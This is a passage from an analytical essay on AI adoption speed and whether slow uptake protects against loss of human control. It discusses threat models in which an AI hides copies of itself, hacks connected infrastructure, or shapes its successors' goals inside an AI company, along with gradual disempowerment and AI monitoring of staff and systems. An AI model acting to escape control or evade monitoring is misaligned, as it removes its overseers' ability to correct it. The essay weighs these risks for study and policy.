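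About 6 percent of respondents attributed at least 5 percent of operating profit to AI and called its value significant. Nearly three-quarters of these "high performers" reported that their organizations had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the rest. David would expect this pattern, but it doesn't prove that redesign causes profit. There were only 92 high performers, and a manager who credits AI with higher profits may also tend to describe ordinary changes as fundamental. Successful companies may also have more money to spend on redesign.

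The Census data support the same link with a much larger sample. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney and colleagues report a correlation between using AI in more business functions and better commercial performance. Of the firms that used AI, 57 percent had it in three functions or fewer. Only 2 percent of firms had cut jobs because of AI. Haltiwanger noted that these cuts were concentrated among firms that had made large organizational changes, and he did not rule out cuts at other firms once they reorganized too.

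#### Where is the productivity?

By workers' own estimates, generative AI saved 2.2 percent of all work hours in May 2026, up from 1.4 percent in late 2024. That averages about 53 minutes per worker in a 40-hour week. If workers turned all of that time into extra output, productivity would rise by roughly 2 percent, a large gain for a technology this new.

Most of AI's effect does not seem to have reached company accounts. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives, and nine in ten saw no effect on productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or less than half a percent a year. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives of typical American companies for *AI, Productivity, and Work*. They called adoption "widespread but shallow" and found that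 measured gains were smaller than executives perceived.

Both sets of answers can be accurate. An accountant who finishes a report 20 minutes early might check it more carefully, answer some email or go home. The company gains only when someone gives the accountant more clients or changes who does what. Workers may also overestimate how much time they save.

National statistics show early signs of a gain from AI. In March 2026 the economist Imas judged in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that a large upward revision to the US data showed signs of AI's effect, which he had not seen in earlier figures. But spending on AI makes such data hard to interpret. Lichtenberg puts American investment in AI hardware at $697 billion a year above its 2022 level, a rise equal to 2.1 percent of the economy. Some of that spending counts as output as soon as workers build a data centre, whether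 or not anyone uses it well.

Ding told his launch audience not to expect significant productivity gains from AI before 2030, and this evidence is consistent with that forecast. Electricity took about four decades to produce such gains, so four years of small gains from AI are too few to tell whether its delay will be long or short.

### Are armed forces moving faster?

Adoption-capacity theory implies that a rich military can buy AI more easily than it can reorganize around it. In August 2025, Horowitz and Radha Iyengar Plumb, a former head of the Pentagon's digital and AI office, wrote about the Pentagon's delays in adopting AI. Six months later, Horowitz and Kahn argued that military adoption was outpacing international cooperation. Both claims can be true, because a military can adopt AI more slowly than the technology improves but still faster than diplomats can negotiate rules for it.

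The American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was a large-scale test. Newsweek reported in November that the Maven system, supplied by the software company Palantir, had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven grew out of the Pentagon programme for analysing drone video that began in 2017 and that Horowitz discussed in 2018. Going from a first project to use on this scale therefore took about nine years, much less than the decades between the first radio sets and a fully equipped air force.

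Horowitz's theory can explain the speed. He had singled out Project Maven as a use of AI that threatened nobody's career, and software that finds targets for existing aircraft and missiles leaves pilots and commanders in their jobs. Replacing piloted jets with a swarm of cheap drones would be a harder test. The number of targets also doesn't measure accuracy, and one strike in that war hit a school in the town of Minab.

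The war contradicts the simple claim that armed forces take decades to use AI for anything important. It does not contradict Ding and Dafoe's claim that AI's broad effect on militaries takes decades, because one heavily used system is not a general-purpose military transformation.

### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

Wei and Solingen ask whether AI could drive its own spread. That possibility is the most serious challenge to the historical pattern, because AI might ease the shortage of skills that slowed earlier technologies.

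A plumbing-parts wholesaler with 30 staff might still track its stock with a program from the 1990s. To connect that program to online orders, the owner used to need a programmer, who would spend weeks learning how the business worked. Now an AI agent could read the old program, write and test the connection, and then answer questions from the warehouse staff. As agents improve, the owner would need less expert help with the next change, as would other owners with old stock programs. In Horowitz's terms, AI would lower the financial cost of adoption and might supply some of the organizational capital too.

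#### Evidence that this is happening

In McKinsey's survey, 32 percent of respondents said their organizations had decided against buying at least one piece of software because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. Technology companies did this most often, with health care close behind. If hospitals can build software they used to buy, a shortage of programmers is holding them back less. The figure does not show whether the resulting software was good or changed how anyone worked.

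Another clue is that applications to start businesses in the United States reached new highs in 2025 and 2026. Haltiwanger sees a particularly sharp rise in applications for businesses likely to have no employees. His working hypothesis is that AI can do much of the work of a support staff, such as setting up a website and dealing with customers. New firms can also organize their work around AI from the start because they have no existing operations to protect.

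Businesses as a whole have also moved faster than they planned. The latest Census figure was 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses had predicted six months earlier. But McKinsey's respondents overestimated how often AI would reduce jobs. In 2025, 32 percent expected AI to shrink their organization's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14 percent reported that it had contributed to a reduction. These errors suggest that managers underestimate how quickly people will start using AI and overestimate how quickly it will change their organizations.

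#### Evidence against it

In McKinsey's data, the share of respondents whose organizations were expanding their use of AI agents beyond trials rose from 27 to 40 percent between 2025 and 2026 at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, but stayed at 22 percent at smaller ones. If AI were making up for a shortage of skilled staff, organizations with the fewest engineers should be gaining the most and starting to catch up. Even the smaller companies are fairly large by ordinary standards, so the result doesn't contradict Haltiwanger's hypothesis about one-person businesses, but it is the best evidence so far that skilled staff and money still matter.

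AI help also costs money. About a fifth of McKinsey's respondents reported that operating costs had limited their organization's use of AI. High performers reported this limit for coding agents about three times as often as others did. An organization that uses an AI agent in place of a scarce engineer still has to pay for computing, and the bill grows with use.

Executives do not expect a surge in AI adoption. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, only about 4 percent of firms, on net, expected in mid-2026 to start using AI over the next three years. These forecasts deserve limited trust because many businesses underestimated their own use of AI.

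### What would still slow it down?

Even an excellent AI engineer would not remove several obstacles to adoption, including the law. A hospital could have an AI system that chose medicines better than its doctors, but in most countries only a licensed person may prescribe them, and courts would hold people responsible for mistakes. Legislators can change such rules quickly when they want to, as governments often do in wartime, but doctors would have good reason to resist losing authority.

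Trust would remain a problem even without legal barriers. A manager who does not trust a system's output has to pay someone to check it, and if checking takes as long as doing the work, the system saves nothing. AI can help with checking, but then the manager has to trust that AI. More reliable systems would gradually ease this problem, but competition might lead some managers to stop checking too soon.

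Physical equipment changes more slowly. AI can design a better warehouse in an afternoon, but people still have to build it, and the owner may prefer to keep the old one, as many factory owners did in David's account. AI companies also depend on builders for their data centres. Lichtenberg reported that Goldman Sachs economists estimate construction jobs related to data centres are 319,000 above the normal trend. Robots could eventually speed up building, but someone would have to build them first.

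AI also needs information that other people control. The wholesaler's agent could convert old files into a new format overnight, but it could not make a supplier share its prices or a bank open its records. Often an experienced employee knows the information but never wrote it down.

A software company faces few of these obstacles because its product, tools and records are already digital, while a hospital or a railway faces all of them. AI will most likely change software and some office work within years, and physical industries much more slowly. If so, diffusion theory would describe the economy as a whole fairly well but overestimate the delay in its most digital parts. Ding and Dafoe's estimate that AI's gestation could last until the 2050s would be too late for some military uses, such as cyber operations and intelligence analysis, and more plausible for the rest.

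### What to look for by 2029

The table uses measures that already exist, so anyone can check them again in three years. If AI's share of work hours grew as fast as electric motors' share of horsepower did between 1899 and 1919, about 2.5 percentage points a year, it would reach about 14 percent in 2029. The other thresholds are rough judgments.

| Measure | Latest figure | Would favour the historical pattern | Would favour a break with it |
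|---|---|---|---|
| US work hours that involve generative AI | 6.3% | About 14% or less | A third or more |
| Organizations that credit AI with any operating profit | 37% | Still below half | A large majority |
| Employees at adopting organizations who strongly agree that AI has transformed work there | 14% | Below a quarter | About half |
| Companies expanding use of AI agents | 40% of large, 22% of smaller | Gap persists or widens | Smaller companies catch up without hiring many engineers |

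The last row is the best test of whether AI eases the skills shortage, because it separates companies that already have engineers from those that do not. A rise in the number of people using AI would do very little to settle the disagreement, since both sides expect it.

National productivity growth would be more convincing evidence of AI's spread than any survey, if it stayed high after spending on data centres levelled off and appeared in industries such as retail and transport as well as technology. The military equivalent would be an armed force that used AI throughout its supply, maintenance and training, and cut or created whole categories of job to do so. If no major military has done that by the early 2030s, despite the incentive the Iran war gave them all, Horowitz's emphasis on organizational capital will look well founded.

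## Does slow uptake protect against loss of control?

If hospitals, power companies and armies take decades to reorganize around AI, people may stay in charge of them for that long. Narayanan and Kapoor make this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that cites Ding's book. They see AI as a tool that people can keep control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

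They call the essay a statement of a worldview and its predictions a median outcome, and they attach no probabilities. They describe a period in which AI is far more advanced than today's but not superintelligent. They consider the idea of superintelligence incoherent as people usually state it, and they say they do not know what will come after the period they describe.

### Why slow deployment could keep people in control

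Narayanan and Kapoor use the same three stages as Ding: invention, innovation (or application) and diffusion. In an example from the legal journal Jotwell, the stages are a new language model, a legal research tool built on it, and the tool's spread among law firms. A company might complete the first stage in months, but the last depends on thousands of lawyers, their clients and the courts.

The later stages can also hold back the earlier ones. In slides for a World Bank event, Narayanan argued that AI has learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. If he is right, developers need people to use AI in real work before they can improve it, and people take time to adopt new tools.

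Much of the evidence for slow adoption comes from decisions where mistakes can do serious harm. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, quotes several of these examples to dispute them. Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to predict how a person will behave or fare, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. One reason is that complicated models are hard to test for every situation in which they will be used. Epic, a health records company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

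Learning is also slower when mistakes are dangerous. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improve in a similar way, since better software lets a car drive in more places and collect more data. But this process has taken more than two decades, because a mistake on the road can kill someone and engineers can expand where and when the cars drive only a little at a time.

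Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. An AI might be able to run a power station better than its operators, but it has no power over the station until somebody connects it to the controls. They think people and organizations will mostly keep the choice of whether to make such connections, and that a growing share of people's work will consist of controlling AI.

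A hospital pharmacy shows how a slow handover could help. At first the hospital lets an AI check prescriptions for errors. Three years later the AI suggests doses and a pharmacist approves them. If the AI misjudges doses for children, the pharmacists notice while they still know how to do the job, and the hospital can go back to the old system the same afternoon. If the hospital had put the AI in charge in the first month and dismissed the pharmacists, it would have discovered the fault only after patients were harmed, with no pharmacists left to take over.

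Dean Ball, a policy writer who advised the White House on AI in 2025, makes the related argument that stories of sudden takeover ignore the decades it would take to integrate AI into the physical world. An AI depends on the people who run its data centres and power lines, so it would need their cooperation until it could replace them.

This is a good reason to doubt that AIs could run the whole economy without people within a year or two of being invented. It is a weaker reason to doubt that people could lose control in that time. People would already have lost control if an AI had hidden copies of itself on computers around the world and nobody could find them all, even if people still drove the trucks and repaired the power lines. Much of the physical world is also already connected to computers, because banks, telephone networks and power grids spent decades connecting their equipment.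 An AI that was good at hacking could use those connections without anyone adopting AI.

### The 2026 version of the argument

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with Rishi Bommasani. They wrote that the debate needs more people who take seriously both AI's power to transform society and the obstacles that slow its effects. They think many AI executives see only the power, and that people who defend existing professions and rules tend to see only the obstacles. They still expect the pace of change to depend mainly on people and organizations.

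However, they now give much more attention to AI research. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the speed of progress in AI methods was "not directly relevant" to its impacts, but the first item on the new research agenda is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They say they take it seriously because their model of progress differs from the one behind most forecasts, and they want to test both models and get early warnings.

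Their main evidence against a quick loop is that AI has improved rapidly at tasks where anyone can check the result, such as making a program pass its tests, but does much worse at open-ended tasks, where part of the job is deciding what is worth doing. When Kapoor and colleagues had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

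That experiment tests the ability the loop would eventually need, so it is more relevant than most benchmarks. But much of the work at an AI company is checkable. An engineer can see within hours whether a change makes training cheaper or raises a model's score. AI could therefore speed up research a lot even if people still chose the questions and supplied the best ideas.

Kapoor and colleagues also treat slow uptake as something to improve. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. They ask how regulators could make trials faster, a question that people who point out this delay often leave out. If uptake becomes faster in many fields, people will have less time to notice problems. Kapoor and colleagues would rely instead on a broad set of defences, with society's resilience at the centre and alignment as one part.

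They had already limited the slow-uptake argument in May 2026 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that it applies to jobs and the economy. Their view of misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption".

An AI that acts against its developers, like a human attacker, needs no approval from a hospital board or a regulator. But it has to run on computers that someone else owns and can switch off, which is one disadvantage compared with a human attacker. Its chances of success would depend on how well it could hide or copy itself and how carefully its owners watched it. Adoption rates in other industries are little help in judging either.

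### Do the boldest adopters set the pace?

The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious adopters, "whereas in fact the speed of adoption will be determined by the most aggressive".

Its first example is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. After an update in 2025, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company briefly took it down, then put it back, and millions of people went on using it to check facts. The project also points to people who took up AI without waiting for their employers. In one study, 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and in another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. Hospitals still have no good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but in the project's view AI has spread in medicine anyway.

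These examples show that people can start using a general AI system quickly, which the surveys of American workers also found. They say less about control. A doctor who types in a treatment plan and asks for possible problems still decides on the treatment. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about how soon organizations will let AI make such decisions by itself, and doctors' use of ChatGPT is only indirect evidence about that. (The doctors might gradually stop thinking for themselves, but that danger grows with adoption and needs its own discussion.)

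The boldest adopter matters more than the average one when failures can spread. Suppose that 99 hospitals keep their pharmacists and one lets an AI set every dose. If the AI fails, it harms only that hospital's patients, and the other 99 hospitals learn from the mistake, so the average adopter matters more. Now suppose that 99 laboratories keep their AI agents off the internet and one does not, and its agent copies itself onto other people's computers. The other 99 laboratories' caution does not protect them. The AI Futures Project is therefore right about failures that spread, but mostly wrong about local ones.

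The project's story also needs few adopters, and the important ones it names are the AI companies, the government and the military. In a survey it cites, 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, which *AI 2027* had not expected until late 2026. The military's heavy use of Maven in Iran in 2026 also supports the project on this point. But so far the government and the military have used AI mostly for particular jobs within existing chains of command.

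According to the project, teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so the two decades spent on self-driving cars can't be the minimum the task requires. AI needs far more examples than a person to learn the same thing, but developers may fix that.

This answers only part of Narayanan and Kapoor's point, because learning to drive safely is different from convincing other people that one can. An examiner can pass a teenager after a short test because everyone knows roughly how teenagers drive and what mistakes they make. Fatal crashes are rare, so a new kind of driver has to cover an enormous distance before anyone can tell whether it kills fewer people than human drivers do. Better learning would shorten the time it takes to become safe much more than the time it takes to show it.

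### What if the danger starts inside an AI company?

None of those delays applies strongly to the companies that build AI. They already own the models and, as the AI Futures Project notes, face little regulation, so their researchers could be using a new model within weeks or even days. The companies also have a strong motive to adopt new models quickly. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the papers Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that recursive self-improvement is the company's core business plan.

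Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI's benefits and risks arise "primarily from AI deployment rather than from development". But a company that uses an AI to write the training code for its next model has already deployed that AI, where few outsiders can inspect it.

An AI company could lose control of its models much as one does in *AI 2027*, where models take over the research and shape their successors' goals. The company might notice nothing wrong, because each new model is better at its work than the last. None of this requires a hospital, army or bank to adopt anything. But fast internal use is not enough by itself. A model must also have a goal its developers did not intend and be able to pass it on, and the developers must miss the signs.

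Anthropic has warned investors about part of this risk. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in its filing that as it uses its Claude models to speed up its own work, it may lose sight of processes that become "difficult for any individual or group of humans to understand and control". It plans to record all critical AI-development activity and use AI to look for worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems. That is a reasonable answer if the monitoring AI is trustworthy, which depends on the same training methods used for the systems it monitors.

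#### How much faster is the research?

The best outside evidence is the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, held about 15 interviews, and studied Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

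METR tracked an index that combines models' scores on many tests. It found that since October 2025 the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had therefore made about two years of its earlier progress in one year. METR tentatively estimates that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

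The figure is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other analyses of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that adding other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. One explanation METR considered for the lower number is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement. Most of the test tasks also have clear answers, and Kapoor and colleagues agree that AI is improving fast at that kind of work.

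METR said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other AI developers. Researchers at both organizations were also quite unsure how to interpret that evidence. Readers therefore have to take much of the case on trust, though METR was not paid for the work and was free to publish its overall conclusions.

Five days later Anthropic reported that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold applies when the company observes or expects AI to make its models improve twice as fast as they would without it, among other conditions. Anthropic said it based this decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have met the threshold, although it was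 uncertain.

As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the research is heading. A forecast is useful because test scores measure research already done, and a company that waits for them may act too late. Anthropic told investors that it had once before noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But Anthropic has not published its forecast, so outsiders cannot check it. The company did not name the future models it had in mind or say how much acceleration it expected from them.

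Faster research also does not necessarily mean greater danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Speed matters mostly because it leaves people less time to examine each model before the next one arrives, unless AI speeds up safety research equally.

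#### What could slow the loop down?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what METR's figure means given that models improve partly because researchers find better methods and partly because companies use more computing power to train them. If each normally supplies half of the progress, as *AI 2027* assumes, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total while the contribution from computing power stays the same. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3 times. *AI 2027* gave its fictional Agent-2 a threefold speed-up, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges that Anthropic is several months ahead of that story's timeline.

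Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and computing for experiments matter equally, so the pace of progress in methods grows with the square root of each. To triple that pace without more computing, a company needs the equivalent of nine times the labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the labour has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough guess is that AI now makes each Anthropic researcher about ten times as productive.

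That is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report, but people are bad at estimating such gains. METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic in May for relying too much on a staff survey, partly because METR's earlier research had found answers to such surveys hard to trust.

If AI multiplied research labour by ten again, to a hundred times its old level, methods would improve ten times as fast as they used to, up from about three times, because their rate of improvement grows with the square root of labour. With the other half of progress unchanged, the overall pace would rise from about twice the old rate to about five and a half times. That increase is far smaller than the tenfold gain in labour, and it would be smaller still if new ideas became harder to find, but the pace would still be very fast. Cotra thinks that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings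 leads to superintelligence within a year.

Even the square-root model may overstate the strength of the loop. It assumes that enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of computing, so a company with unlimited AI researchers and a single chip would make unlimited progress. In reality, researchers can answer some questions only by running experiments, which require computing. If such experiments hold up most of the work, a company will gain little from more AI researchers after a certain point.

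Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that computing may already explain much of the speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing used to train models as the cause, but Anthropic would also have had a strong reason to buy more computing for experiments as its researchers became more productive. Tadepalli calculates that counting this would bring AI's share of the acceleration below half. One way to get this result is to multiply METR's 80 percent by 55 percent, labour's share of progress in the model Tadepalli uses, which gives 44 percent. If Tadepalli is right, further acceleration depends partly on chips, electricity and data centres, whose supply can grow only so fast.

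Another, simpler explanation for some of the speed-up is that companies sometimes find a better method and progress jumps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that three of its four measures had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Those models improved about two to three times as fast as others. If some of Anthropic's recent gains came from a similar new method, progress might slow again once the company had exhausted it.

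These limits are a reason to doubt the fastest forecasts, but METR saw nothing obvious that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. They also do little to support the argument from slow uptake, since most would exist even if every business had already adopted AI.

Money links uptake more directly to the danger inside the laboratory. Anthropic must eventually pay for its computing with what customers spend on AI. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, it has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing and has $131 billion in hand. If businesses took up AI slowly for many years, companies like Anthropic would have to scale back, which would reduce that danger. But Anthropic was already profitable in 2026, and investors can cover a gap for some time. Slow uptake would probably take years to have this effect, whereas the acceleration METR measured happened in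 one year.

### An example with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how much slow uptake could reduce the risk, and on what assumptions. All the numbers are invented, not estimates of the real risk.

Suppose the chance of losing control of AI in a given year is *a* + *b* × *S*, where *S* is the share of the economy that uses AI agents. Here *a* is the risk that exists however few businesses use AI, such as the risk from an AI company's use of its own models, and *b* is the extra yearly risk if the whole economy used agents.

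Over ten years, *S* rises steadily from 0 to 0.8 if uptake is fast, and from 0 to 0.4 if it is slow. Its average is therefore 0.4 in the fast case and 0.2 in the slow one. The ten-year total is 10*a* + 4*b* for fast uptake and 10*a* + 2*b* for slow uptake.

| Where most of the risk arises | *a* | *b* | Ten-year risk, fast uptake | Ten-year risk, slow uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the wider economy | 0.1% | 1% | 1% + 4% = 5% | 1% + 2% = 3% |
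| Inside AI companies | 0.4% | 0.25% | 4% + 1% = 5% | 4% + 0.5% = 4.5% |

(Adding yearly risks slightly overstates the total chance, because people can lose control for the first time only once. At these sizes the difference is small.)

With fast uptake, the total risk is 5 percent in both rows. Slow uptake removes two-fifths of that risk in the first row and a tenth in the second, so the total alone does not show how much slow uptake would help. Slow uptake cannot remove more than half the risk, because it halves *S* and does not change *a*.

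The first row is roughly Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 position that the risks come mainly from deployment. The second is closer to the AI Futures Project's position. The two groups have argued a good deal about how fast AI will spread, but even if they agreed on *S*, they could still disagree about whether slow uptake gives much protection.

The example also leaves out how the three quantities affect one another. If faster AI research doubled *a*, the ten-year risk in the second row would rise by 4 percentage points, eight times the reduction from slow uptake. In the first row, it would rise by 1 point, half the reduction from slow uptake.

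Slow uptake might raise *a*. Suppose banks and power companies were slow to use AI to defend their networks, while an escaped AI or a criminal gang had the newest tools. If that raised *a* in the second row from 0.4 to 0.45 percent, the risk with slow uptake would be 4.5 + 0.5 = 5 percent, and slow uptake would no longer reduce the risk. A small error in *a* can therefore change the result more than a large error in *S*.

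Counting only ten years also makes slow uptake look safer than it is. An economy that reaches 0.8 after twenty years instead of ten will eventually face the same yearly risk, unless people use the extra decade to make AI agents safer. In the pharmacy, the slow handover helped because the pharmacists noticed the fault and the hospital acted on it. That kind of learning would lower *b* in the formula, and it could easily reduce the risk more than the delay itself.

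Diffusion theory can help forecast *S* for a country, and adoption-capacity theory can do something similar for an army. Neither theory gives an estimate of *a* or *b*. To find out which row is closer to the truth, someone would have to study what AI systems do inside the companies that build them, how well staff can follow it, and how often a failure spreads beyond where it starts.

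## Can widespread adoption itself weaken human control?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how widespread adoption could weaken human control even if no AI escapes or plots against anyone. Companies, governments and private citizens adopt AI because it is useful to them, and after enough of these decisions people have little say over how the economy or the state runs. If this is right, slow adoption would delay the problem but not prevent it. An AI company could also lose control of a model inside its own laboratory, but that could happen while the rest of the economy worked much as before.

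### How institutions could stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and markets serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy. But these institutions also cannot run without people. A government has reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and fairly content, because they pay its taxes, staff its offices and fill its army. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate this dependence because no society has ever been without it.

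They expect AI to weaken it in several steps.

1. Companies and governments give AI work that people used to do, because it is cheaper or better. Training a human expert takes years, while copying a trained AI takes only more computing power.
2. Competitors have to follow. A company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that does not, and a country that relies on people for defence and planning fears falling behind one that relies on AI.
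3. Wages fall as a share of the economy. In the United States, they have stayed at about 60 percent of output for over a century. With less money in ordinary people's hands, companies have less reason to make what those people want.
4. Governments depend less on their citizens. If most tax revenue comes from AI companies' profits, a government loses little when its citizens are badly educated or refuse to work.
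5. Each loss makes the others worse. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying against laws that would stop them.

Culture could change in a similar way. Until now, every idea has needed people to pass it on, so a belief that ruined its believers tended to die out with them. AI systems could keep such a belief in circulation and make it more persuasive.

In the milder version of this scenario, people live on investments or government payments and may be better off than today, but most economic activity serves purposes they did not choose. In the harsher version, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs.

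The best historical evidence for these steps is the "rentier state", whose government is funded by oil or similar income instead of by taxing its people. Such a government can more easily ignore its citizens while it pays to keep the army and the elite loyal. Norway is one exception. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive a change in the source of government revenue. But Norway is an incomplete test, because oil never replaced its workers, police or soldiers.

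### Why competition pushes people out

Ding's and Horowitz's theories help explain why this danger could be hard to avoid, although neither scholar was writing about it. Both theories predict that slow adopters lose ground, as Britain did with carriers and Japan with computers, which gives governments a reason to adopt quickly and reorganize thoroughly.

Reorganizing work around AI often means removing the steps where work waits for a person. An office that pays for AI but still has someone read and approve every step misses much of the gain, like a factory that bought an electric motor but kept its old shafts and belts.

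Suppose two freight companies each charge $100 for a delivery that costs them $96. Of that, $6 pays for staff who check the AI's routes, and their checks prevent mistakes that would cost $2. A company that stops checking cuts its costs to $92. It can charge $95 and make a profit, while its rival would lose money at that price. The rival has to stop checking too, or close. Each company's decision makes financial sense, but nobody at either company now knows the routes well enough to notice if the AI starts to plan them badly in some new way.

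In Ding's theory, a country needs ordinary engineers to lead in AI, so a government that wants to lead has a strong reason to educate its people. Kulveit and colleagues want to preserve this kind of dependence on people, which could slow the loss of human control. If AI took over the engineers' work, the government's reason to educate people would weaken just as the risk of losing control became more serious.

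The resistance that Horowitz found in armed forces also slows adoption. When officers block a drone to protect their careers, they keep people in positions where they can refuse an order. This resistance may be useful for human control, even though it is a failure in terms of military power.

### Would people notice and stop it?

One objection is that voters would see what was happening and pass laws against it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the pressures on the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another, as when the tobacco industry used its money for decades to influence both governments and public opinion. But the example also counts against them. Many governments did eventually restrict smoking, though only after many people had died, and far fewer people in rich countries smoke now. However, those governments still needed people, and AI might change that.

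They also warn that a solution in one area can cause trouble in another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would have money to spend but would depend on the government for it. This warning is fair, but it doesn't show that payments would make things worse overall, since people with no income would have even less power.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for assuming, as Atoosa Kasirzadeh does in a similar account, that AI progress continues uninterrupted while humans gradually lose power. Mass unemployment could cause riots, new laws, or a recession in which spending on AI collapses. Any of these might interrupt the process while people still had the power to change it. A critic can therefore accept every step in the argument and still doubt that all of them would happen without interruption.

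Somebody would also remain in charge if AI systems did what their owners wanted. If an investor's AI runs a company as the investor wishes, power has moved from workers to the investor, which is a serious problem but a different one from people in general losing control. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI would do too much work, too fast, for people to oversee, so an owner might hold the title to a business without knowing what it was doing. This is plausible, since many people already own small parts of thousands of companies through their pensions and control none of them.

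The argument is weakest in its claim that the loss would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions, that people lose their influence and that they lose every realistic means of getting it back. Most of the steps above concern only the first. The automation of police and armies bears most directly on the second, because soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd have often been a people's last protection. Rulers have a motive to automate those forces, since a machine under their control does not plan a coup. But Horowitz's theory suggests that forces led by people with careers to protect will reorganize slowly, so the step that would make the loss permanent may be one of the slowest.

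People could lose influence while keeping their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, expects workers to compete first with teams of people and AI, and only later with AI alone. If people in such teams adopted the AI's values and still outperformed everyone else, economic and cultural work could drift away from what people want, even with people still doing some of it. The study does not treat all deference to AI as harmful, though, and someone who follows good advice may be entirely in control.

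### Does AI make human judgment more important?

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, the security scholar who put the chance of AGI at about zero, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about war. They argue that AI makes people more important because it replaces only part of a decision.

They set out the reasoning in an earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020). A decision requires data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in a photograph is a tank. Judgment means deciding what matters and how much, such as how many civilian deaths would make an attack on the tank wrong. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more of it, and more butter to go with it. Likewise, when AI makes prediction cheaper, armed forces make more predictions, and someone has to judge what to do about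 each one.

Whether a machine can take over a task depends on the data and on how hard the judgment is.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goals | Machines do well, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as in targeting errors |
| Difficult judgment | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

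Goldfarb and Lindsay think combat usually combines poor data with difficult judgment. They therefore expect junior soldiers to make more politically important decisions, and enemies to use disinformation and moral controversy to attack the judgment of AI-equipped forces. Wars could become longer and less decisive.

If they are right, competition would work against the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. An army that removed people from its decisions would fight worse, and its rivals would learn to keep people involved. The disagreement is largely about whether people's involvement improves an organization's performance or merely slows it down. That probably depends on the task. A person who checks every parcel label slows a warehouse down, but a soldier who knows that a targeted building has become a hospital can prevent a disastrous strike.

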